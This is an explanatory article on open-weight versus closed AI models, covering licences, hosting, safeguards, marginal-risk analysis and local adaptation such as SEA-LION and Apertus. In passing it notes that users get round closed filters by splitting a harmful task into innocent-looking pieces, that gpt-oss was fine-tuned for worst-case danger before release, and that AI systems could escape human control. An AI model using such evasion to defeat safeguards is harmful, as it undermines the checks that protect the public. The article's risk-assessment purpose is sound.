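# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models Compared by Their Consequences: Adaptation, Abuse Monitoring and Update Control

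## What separates an open-weight model from a closed one?

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then determine what the model outputs for any given input. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. The developer of a closed model withholds the weights and offers the model as a service, on servers run by the developer or a licensed host. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and the GLM series from the Chinese company Z.ai are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude models are closed. OpenAI's main GPT models are also closed, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss.

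An open-weight model has downloadable weights, but the label implies nothing about its training data, training code or licence, as *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists use, warns. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation, and few releases include all four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, therefore considers "open source" the wrong name for most downloadable models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is typical. Its weights are free to download, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news report on the release, lists its training data and methods as undisclosed.

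### Running a model and changing it

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into memory and uses them in a long series of calculations on the user's text, producing the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The weights alone are not enough to run the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release also includes the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it.

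Large open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that the model has 753 billion parameters (another word for weights) and is a 1.51-terabyte download, or about two bytes per parameter. Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the file, usually with some loss of quality. The same model takes about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and about 380 at half a byte. The developer's model card for the next version, *GLM-5.3*, links to 37 compressed versions. Even so, far more people can download a model of this size than can run it, and many users of open-weight models rent them from a company that has the hardware.

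Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Later training can change a model's abilities a great deal. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to the training it did afterwards, including a rise from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. Few outsiders have Z.ai's resources, but anyone with the weights can train the model further. Some closed developers also offer fine-tuning, but they train the model on their own servers with examples the customer sends, and the altered weights stay there.

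Most software uses a closed model through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another. The customer's program sends text and receives text back, without getting access to the model's weights.

### One request, two routes

Suppose a software company's program sends a file of code to a model and asks for a list of security holes.

With a closed model, the request reaches the host with a key that identifies the company's account, and the host's filters examine it. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that sort text into risky and harmless, on every request to its Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 models. If they flag a request as an attempt to build an exploit, a less capable model may answer instead. Some kinds of request get no answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on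 that model also cover material the user never typed, including files, search results and stored memory. A programmer who uses the API can name a substitute model in advance. If the substitute is busy, the API returns a refusal notice with a category, such as "cyber", and the name of a model to try, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*.

The host also decides which versions customers can use. OpenAI sells dated snapshots, such as one of GPT-5.5 from 23 April 2026, so a customer can stay with one version for as long as OpenAI keeps running it. The host can log how its models are used. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring records for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. Customers with OpenAI's approval can have their content left out, but OpenAI reserves the right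 to end that exemption for particular models and customers when it investigates severe risks. Finally, the host can shut down a service for everyone, as OpenAI did with its video-generation API on 24 September 2026.

If the same company downloads GLM-5.2, its engineers run the model on their own machines with free server software and point their program at an address inside the company's network. The code never leaves the building. The engineers decide which logs to keep, and Z.ai receives none of them. The only filters are those the company installs, although the model may still refuse a request because of its training. The model stays the same until someone replaces the file on the disk. If Z.ai finds a flaw and publishes a corrected model, the company has to download it, and nobody can make it do so. The company can stop its own server at any time, but nobody can stop all the servers that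 other people run. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that anyone determined can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere.

So self-hosting transfers all of the host's powers to the user. This is excellent for a bank with confidential files, but it also means that a criminal who hosts the model controls the logs that would incriminate them.

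### Weights, licence and host

People often confuse three separate facts about a model: whether the public can download the weights, what the licence permits, and who runs the servers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates the difference between the first two with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can download both, but Meta wrote its own licence, with conditions on adaptation and redistribution, while DeepSeek used the MIT licence, a standard and very permissive one. Who runs the servers can also vary for the same model. Alibaba releases weights for its Qwen models and also sells Qwen as a paid service, so a firm that "uses Qwen" may or may not be sending its data to Alibaba. OpenAI's gpt-oss was available on Microsoft's cloud from the day of its release, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a government can also run it on classified machines with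 no outside connection and no usage policy to negotiate.

A customer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company is in much the same position as the customer of a closed service. The cloud company has the logs, chooses the filters, decides which version of the model to serve and can stop offering it. For example, the host Featherless lists a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that accepts about 32,000 tokens at a time (*GLM-5.3*, 2026), whereas Z.ai ran several of its published tests with room for a million. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that speed, context length (how much text the model accepts at once), compatibility and error handling differed materially between providers of the same model. Unlike the customer of a closed service, the renter can take the same weights to another host.

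A developer can also install a closed model on a customer's premises. The customer then has the machines and the logs, and the contract settles who may update the model or switch it off. Keeping the weights secret on a customer's machines is hard. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai staff helped to write, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe encryption schemes that would let a model run only after an authorised unlocking step. They add that nobody has demonstrated these schemes on a frontier-scale model. Until someone does, such installations depend mostly on the contract and ordinary security.

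Under vetted access, the host admits only people or organisations it has checked. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security holes. Z.ai used vetting as a temporary step before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access through the API. It released the weights on 25 August 2026, so vetting could no longer restrict who used the model.

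| Arrangement | Can the public download the weights? | Who holds logs and filters | Who controls version and off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | No | Developer or licensed host | Developer or licensed host |
| Closed, vetted access | No | The same, with checks on who may enter | Developer or licensed host |
| Closed, on customer's premises | No | Mostly the customer | Set by contract |
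| Open-weight, rented | Yes | Cloud host | Cloud host, but the customer can move |
| Open-weight, self-hosted | Yes | User | User |
| Fully open | Yes, with data, code and documentation | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

### What "open" licences permit

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they include the licence notice. Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the licence file by the Italian technology company noze, reports that it keeps the MIT wording almost unchanged and adds one condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026) reproduce in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. The condition applies to licensees in the "Model as a Service" business, meaning those that give others access to the model, or to fine-tuning it, with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. If such a licensee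 and its affiliates together have revenue of more than 10 billion US dollars over any twelve consecutive months, the licensee "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason. The condition exempts products with the model built into particular features and firms that only relay requests to another party's servers.

For a university or a start-up, the GLM-5.3 licence is in effect the MIT licence. The largest cloud companies, however, must ask permission, and noze judges that this requirement alone puts GLM-5.3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Brand and Lambert also complain that the English text does not define "affiliates". The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash is under the plain MIT licence.

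Licence terms can become looser or stricter from one release to the next. Brand and Lambert observe that Google and Meta have moved to Apache 2.0, another standard permissive licence, while the Chinese company Moonshot requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells access to its Kimi K3 model. Terms can also differ within a model family, so the family name is a poor guide to them. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache but placed commercial restrictions on a far larger version.

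Most popular models ask very little of their users. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. They found 61.4% under permissive licences and only 21.2% with an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses. (Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, count as having none, because Alibaba's policy appears in neither their model cards nor their licences.)

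### Why a licence binds only people willing to obey it

A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but it doesn't stop the model from running for someone who breaks the terms. To enforce a term, the developer has to learn of the breach, find the person responsible and win the case, and any of these steps can fail. Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical means of monitoring what others do with them. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link. Standard open-source licences also depend on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since it requires a human author.

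Licence terms can also be lost when a model is built into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model was built into an application, the application had a permissive licence that omitted restrictions in the model's licence. A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), found the complete licence text in only 4.2% of the models on Hugging Face that carried a permissive label. Some people who breach a licence have probably never seen its terms. Others may not care about them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need compliance to add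 a contract or control who can download the model.

Licences are still a reasonable way to divide up commercial rights, but they are a weak defence against deliberate misuse. Z.ai's clause is aimed at companies with more than 10 billion dollars in revenue, which have legal departments and advertise the models they host. Those companies will very likely comply or avoid the model, whereas a ransomware gang will use it and ignore the licence.

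### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

The barriers to misuse are technical. Model-level safeguards are trained into the weights, such as a habit of refusing harmful requests, or a lack of knowledge about a subject that the developer kept out of the training data. System-level safeguards are run by the host around the model, such as input and output filters, logging, identity checks and account bans. A copy of the weights includes the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones. A host can also apply different system-level safeguards to the same weights for different customers. Heloir Yan's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes those two products as one model, with the cybersecurity filter lifted for approved users of Mythos.

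A developer that releases a model's weights still has its filters, but it no longer stands between the model and the user. Tse and colleagues list the usual measures for a model of moderate risk, which are checking customers' identity, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model is used, and conclude that all of them depend on that position. The developer can publish a filter with the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues still see some value in it because it prevents accidents and deters unsophisticated users. A conscientious cloud host can put as many filters around an open-weight model as any closed developer does. The filters of closed services also fail, for instance when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

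Five consequences follow from who can obtain the weights and who hosts the model. Adaptation is the freedom to change a model to suit a language, trade or machine that its developer did not plan for. Inspection is what outsiders can learn from the model's internals beyond what they can learn by sending it questions. It does not cover the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out. The spread of dangerous capabilities concerns who becomes able to do harm once a model can be downloaded. This question became pressing when GLM-5.3's hacking skills grew faster than Z.ai had expected. Abuse monitoring is how the host detects and investigates harmful use across its accounts, and it works only where many users go through one host. Update control is the power to change, replace, restrict or withdraw a model that others rely on. A developer with this power can fix a dangerous flaw for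 every customer overnight, or withdraw a model that a hospital has spent a year building its software around.

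## How can a release be judged by its consequences instead of its licence?

The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 sets out what users may legally do with the model. Judging whether Z.ai caused harm by publishing the weights requires comparing what happens if the developer releases them with what happens if it keeps them. Researchers call the difference in risk "marginal risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

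Risk in this sense is expected harm, which depends on how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk over time, stresses that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment even if the weights stay the same.

### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

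1. **The threat.** Who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how? "Cyberattacks" is too broad. "Fraudsters use a model to write phishing emails" is specific enough to study.
2. **The existing risk.** How much of this harm happens without open models? Fraudsters wrote phishing emails by hand for decades.
3. **The existing defences.** These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and legal ones, such as criminal penalties.
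4. **Evidence of added risk.** What does the open model add, given the answers so far? If it only repeats biology from Wikipedia, it adds very little. A mail filter may also stop a phishing email whether a person or a machine wrote it.
5. **The ease of new defences.** Defenders respond to new threats, sometimes with the same models, so the analyst has to estimate how far they can catch up.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models improve or how quickly attackers adapt.

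Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six could not show that open models had made society less safe, though this did not make them wrong. These gaps also explain why the two sides so often failed to address each other's arguments. One researcher would correctly show that an open model gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens but skip step two, and another would correctly reply that the same information is on the internet.

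### An invented example

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*added harm = harm with the release − harm without it*

Gains to defenders, meaning the harm they prevent with the released model and could not have prevented otherwise, should be reported separately from the harm the release causes. A single net figure would hide that the people who gain are often not the people who get hurt, and that one estimate may be much less certain than the other. The harm figure also should not be reduced by what defenders prevent with the model, because that would count their gains twice.

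The following numbers are invented. Suppose misuse of a model causes 4 incidents a month if the weights are open and 1 a month if the model is closed. The developer discovers the danger after 3 months and stops the misuse if the model is closed, but can't if the weights are open. Over 12 months, the open release leads to 48 incidents and the closed service to 3, so releasing the weights adds 45 incidents.

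Now suppose another company would have released an equally capable open model after 5 months anyway, and misusers would have switched to it. The 4 incidents a month would then have happened from that point even without the first release, so only the first 5 months count towards its added harm. The open model had 20 incidents in that time and the closed service would have had 3, so the added harm falls to 17 incidents.

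| Invented case, over 12 months | Incidents if the weights are open | Incidents if the model is closed | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equal open model appears | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| An equal open model appears after 5 months | 48 | 31 (3 + 28 from the other model) | 17 |

If the other model arrives after *T* months, with *T* between 3 and 12, the added harm is 4*T* − 3 incidents. Each month of delay adds four incidents, so the result depends heavily on a date that nobody knows when the decision is made. Five months is at least a realistic guess, since AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. If defenders also prevented one incident a month that they could not have prevented without the open weights, the entry on their line would be 5 for the first five months.

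### Time and irreversibility

A developer that starts with a closed service can publish the weights later, but one that starts by publishing them can't take them back. In the invented example, 9 of the 45 added incidents happen in the first three months, before anyone knows about the danger. The other 36 happen after the discovery, because the weights can't be withdrawn. If an equal open model arrives after 5 months, that number drops to 8. Irreversibility therefore does the most harm when the model is far ahead of anything else people can download.

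This is the reason for releasing in stages. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers start with closed or restricted access and publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. In the example, this policy would have allowed 3 incidents and revealed the danger. However, a closed period without substantial harm is only partial evidence that publishing the weights is safe, because filters and account bans may have prevented misuse that would follow a release.

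A delay can also give defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues published the analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its source, because attackers can't exploit a vulnerability that was fixed before they got a comparable model. During the delay, though, everyone who would have adapted the model has to do without it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps leave out this drawback.

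### Compared with what?

The analyst has to choose a baseline, which is the harm that would occur without the release. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines that AI companies could use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides the options into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. AI developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which type they used.

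Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, since an outsider could do the same once the weights were public. They report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might add slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

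Both comparisons used a post-AI baseline. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one OpenAI test of the practical know-how and troubleshooting that biological work requires. The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. But the best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The release therefore added little to the capability people could already download, which was close to expert level on that test.

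The baseline can also be a closed release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed means safe, so the analyst has to find out how well the closed service's safeguards work. In the invented example, the closed service has 1 incident a month.

Whatever the baseline, the result should be an amount of harm, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

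### How later work has changed the method

Researchers have since tried to quantify the reasoning that Kapoor and colleagues proposed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides cybercrime into scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. In one, criminals attack a small company through a flaw in its public-facing software, then steal and lock its data for ransom. The risk model first estimates a baseline, which is the risk if attackers get no significant help from AI, and then the risk if all of them use it fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases the baseline on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and has at least one expert in the field review each scenario. Because the baseline assumes no significant help from AI, the result measures the total risk that AI adds. To isolate the effect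 of one release, someone would have to rerun the risk model with all the other available AI models included in the baseline.

Tse and colleagues revised the method for open weights. They judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do after fine-tuning, and they decide how much testing it needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level gets standard tests, and one well below gets a lighter check. They also consider society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, so the same model could be too risky in one year and acceptable in another.

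Each change has a weakness. If the closed frontier keeps advancing, a model "well below" it may still be more dangerous than anything that existed two years earlier. And since anyone in the world can download the weights, the relevant resilience may be that of the least prepared country rather than the developer's home country.

The first step in judging a release by its consequences is to list the ways people could misuse the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not do this systematically.

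### When every release looks small

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the developer's previous one. If ten successive releases each raise the number of incidents by 5%, the overall increase is 63%, though no single release looks alarming. Bengio and colleagues raise the same concern about successive releases in general.

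Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose, in the invented example, that two companies release equally dangerous open models on the same day, and that together the models cause no more misuse than one would. If either company had held back, the other's model would still have led to the 48 incidents. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its release added no harm, although the world has 45 more incidents than if both had stayed closed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* anticipated this problem in 2024, warning that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to.

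Several companies have written this kind of reasoning into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can meet such conditions, because companies know too little about each other's models. The risk of misuse would also stay level only if criminals knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily and gained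 nothing from using both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score for a similar clause. It also scored every company below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. Without such a limit, a company cannot tell when small increases in risk have added up to too much.

Some critics reject the whole concept of marginal risk. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it an excuse for building dangerous systems and compares AI companies to a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A commenter argued that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The reply gave the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 99.2%.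 Without one of them it is still 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. Each developer's marginal risk would be even smaller if the other two were more dangerous.

There are good arguments for assessing marginal risk. Williams and colleagues criticise the method but consider it sensible in general, and they think marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk. They note that the nuclear energy and transport sectors already use the method. For example, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. These organisations often can't measure how well either one performs in absolute terms, because the outcomes come too late or remain unknown, but they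 can still compare the two. And if an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another one may not protect anyone.

Much of this dispute depends on who is deciding. A single developer controls only its own release, so the right measure for it is the harm that release adds, provided it doesn't treat its competitors' behaviour as beyond its influence. A government can set terms for all developers at once, so the relevant comparison for it is between a world where everyone releases and one where nobody does. In the example of the two companies, that difference is 45, not zero. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Reporting both baselines would take little effort and would make the gradual increase visible.

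### Catastrophes without a record

Historical frequencies work well for ransomware because attacks are common. They don't show how likely a model is to help someone start a pandemic, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there is no baseline for AI systems that escape human control.

People disagree about what a lack of known attacks shows about an open model's risk. On 6 October 2026, six weeks after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considers this a weakness in the case for banning them. Özcan and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

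Each view is partly right. If serious attacks happened at a steady rate and investigators traced every one to the model behind it, six weeks without an attack would be good evidence that the rate was no more than about two a month. It would be almost no evidence about an attack that happens once in ten years. In practice, investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, so the evidence is weaker still. For rare disasters, analysts have to rely on expert judgement and on tests of what a model can do, such as those on gpt-oss. Both are open to dispute, but they are available before the harm is done.

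### Benefits on another scale

Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't decide whether to release a model, because it has no way of trading benefits against risks. Some benefits can be compared with risks directly, such as the break-ins defenders prevent by using a model and the break-ins it causes. But *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, and nobody knows how to weigh that benefit against cyberattacks.

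Tse and colleagues accept that people will weigh the same model's benefits and risks differently, depending on how much risk they tolerate. That is a fair description, but it leaves the developer deciding on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk. This problem hardly matters for a model too weak to be dangerous, since even modest benefits may outweigh the risk, but it is serious for a model like GLM-5.3, whose benefits and risks are both large.

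### One model, several answers

Kapoor and colleagues examined two kinds of misuse and reached opposite conclusions. The first was finding security holes in software, where they judged the added risk from open models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and defenders used the same tools to find and repair the holes first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. A closed service would not clearly have been safer, since looking for holes is also legitimate work and a filter can't easily distinguish it from an attack.

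The second was fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open image models, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people can fine-tune an open model on a particular person, and then someone with no expertise can use it on a laptop or even a phone. Developers of closed image models can enforce limits on such images. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be considerable because victims had already suffered clear harm and good defences were hard to find.

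These cases involve different models, one for text and one for images, but consequences also vary between uses of a single model. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, they reported a possible increase in biological capability but not in hacking capability. Even "hacking" is too broad a category, since Kapoor and colleagues insist that writing malicious software needs a separate analysis from finding security holes. The weights and the licence are the same for every use, but the existing tools, available defences and potential victims differ.

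The answer for one use can also change over time. The low rating for finding security holes dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. They concluded that its release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders could use them too. A bank with a large security team can run the model on its own code and repair what it finds, but a small clinic without such a team may not discover the same hole until it is attacked.

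## What can users in one country or sector adapt for themselves?

Much of the benefit of open weights goes to users the developer did not plan for, such as a Swiss canton that needs Ukrainian documents translated into Italian. These users can adapt a model in five ways, ranging from writing instructions to retraining it on billions of words. The lighter methods also work with closed models.

### From instructions to retraining

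The simplest method is to give the model written instructions. A hospital can put a page of text before every request, telling the model to answer in Tamil, use the hospital's abbreviations and refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. This doesn't change the weights, and the model may misapply or ignore an instruction.

An organisation can use retrieval to give a model local facts. A program searches the organisation's documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the request, so the model can answer from this year's tax rules even if its training ended before they existed. Staff can update the system by replacing a document. But a model that reads Burmese badly will also read the retrieved Burmese passages badly.

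To fix that, someone has to train the model further. The cheapest common way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices (grids of numbers) alongside them. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used LoRA to make models safer in Hausa, a West African language.

Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, *W*, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. Matrices of this size are normal in a small model. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss model, has an internal width of 4,096, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Apertus* (2025). LoRA builds the change to *W* from two thin matrices, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns:

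*adapted W = W + B × A*

*B* and *A* contain 32,768 numbers each, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the original 16.8 million. The 8 is called the rank. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more numbers, four times as many at rank 32. Training so few numbers saves a lot of memory because the usual methods store about three extra numbers for every weight they adjust. Training produces a small file that loads on top of the original model, and an organisation can keep a different one for each department.

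Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, usually on thousands of example questions and answers. Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, and needs far more text, often billions of tokens. Other methods fall between these two. SeaLLM's developers, for example, updated only the small share of the Southeast Asian model's parameters that they had linked to a particular language, according to *OpenSeal* (2026).

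| Method | What changes | Can customers of a closed service use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text sent with each request | Yes |
| Retrieval | Text sent with each request | Yes, but the host receives the passages |
| LoRA | Small added matrices | For some models, on the developer's terms |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | For some models, on the developer's terms |
| Continued pretraining | All the weights, using far more text | Rarely |

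### Fine-tuning on someone else's servers

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model often can't tell which method the service uses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, note that OpenAI's interface offered "supervised fine-tuning" without specifying how it worked. The provider also chooses which models customers may train. One developer complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that only GPT-4.1 variants were available for supervised fine-tuning, and only o4-mini for training by reward.

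OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A company that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January will therefore have nine days to use the result, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

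Other closed developers have not followed. Tessl, a software company, reports that customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's. These services require no hardware and may be enough for an organisation that needs a small change in style or format, but they are a poor basis for a national language project that expects to build on its own work for ten years.

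### A Southeast Asian model built on Nvidia's

AI Singapore, a government-backed research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the programme adapted two open-weight models from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. The programme first continued their pretraining on Southeast Asian text, translations paired with English, and material on reasoning and code. The reasoning and code material was meant to preserve the models' existing skills. The model then generated answers, which a larger Nemotron model with 550 billion parameters scored token by token, and training moved the smaller model towards the tokens the larger one would have produced.

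AI Singapore tested the results on SEA-HELM, its own set of tests in seven languages, for which native speakers helped write the questions. The larger model improved most in the languages where Nvidia's original was weakest:

| Language | Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Tamil | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Vietnamese | 55.31 | 70.36 |
| Thai | 56.61 | 68.66 |
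| Indonesian | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Average of all seven | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The smaller model gained less. Its average score rose from 46.89 to 51.57, but some individual scores fell, including the one for general knowledge in Malay, which dropped from 61.58 to 53.28.

These gains needed little computing. Continued pretraining of the larger model used 32 Nvidia H200 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for 187 hours, and the second stage used about 112 accelerators for a day. The total of roughly 8,700 accelerator-hours would cost about 26,000 dollars at an assumed rental price of 3 dollars an hour, which a university department could afford. This estimate leaves out staff, data and failed attempts.

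### Building from nothing in Switzerland

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch, which is more expensive than adapting an existing model. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that training used 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English, and up to 4,096 accelerators at a time. Continued pretraining of SEA-LION's larger model used only 33.5 billion tokens, about 1/450 as many.

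In return, the Swiss developers control and publish the data. They left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including copies saved before the opt-out. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual tests, ahead of some models whose developers publish only the weights. The supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026), announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026 and plans regular updates.

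Others can then adapt Apertus instead of starting from scratch. AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on it because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model, according to AI Singapore's Leslie Teo, quoted in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* In June 2026, EPFL also presented MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical AI.

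### Data that can't leave the building

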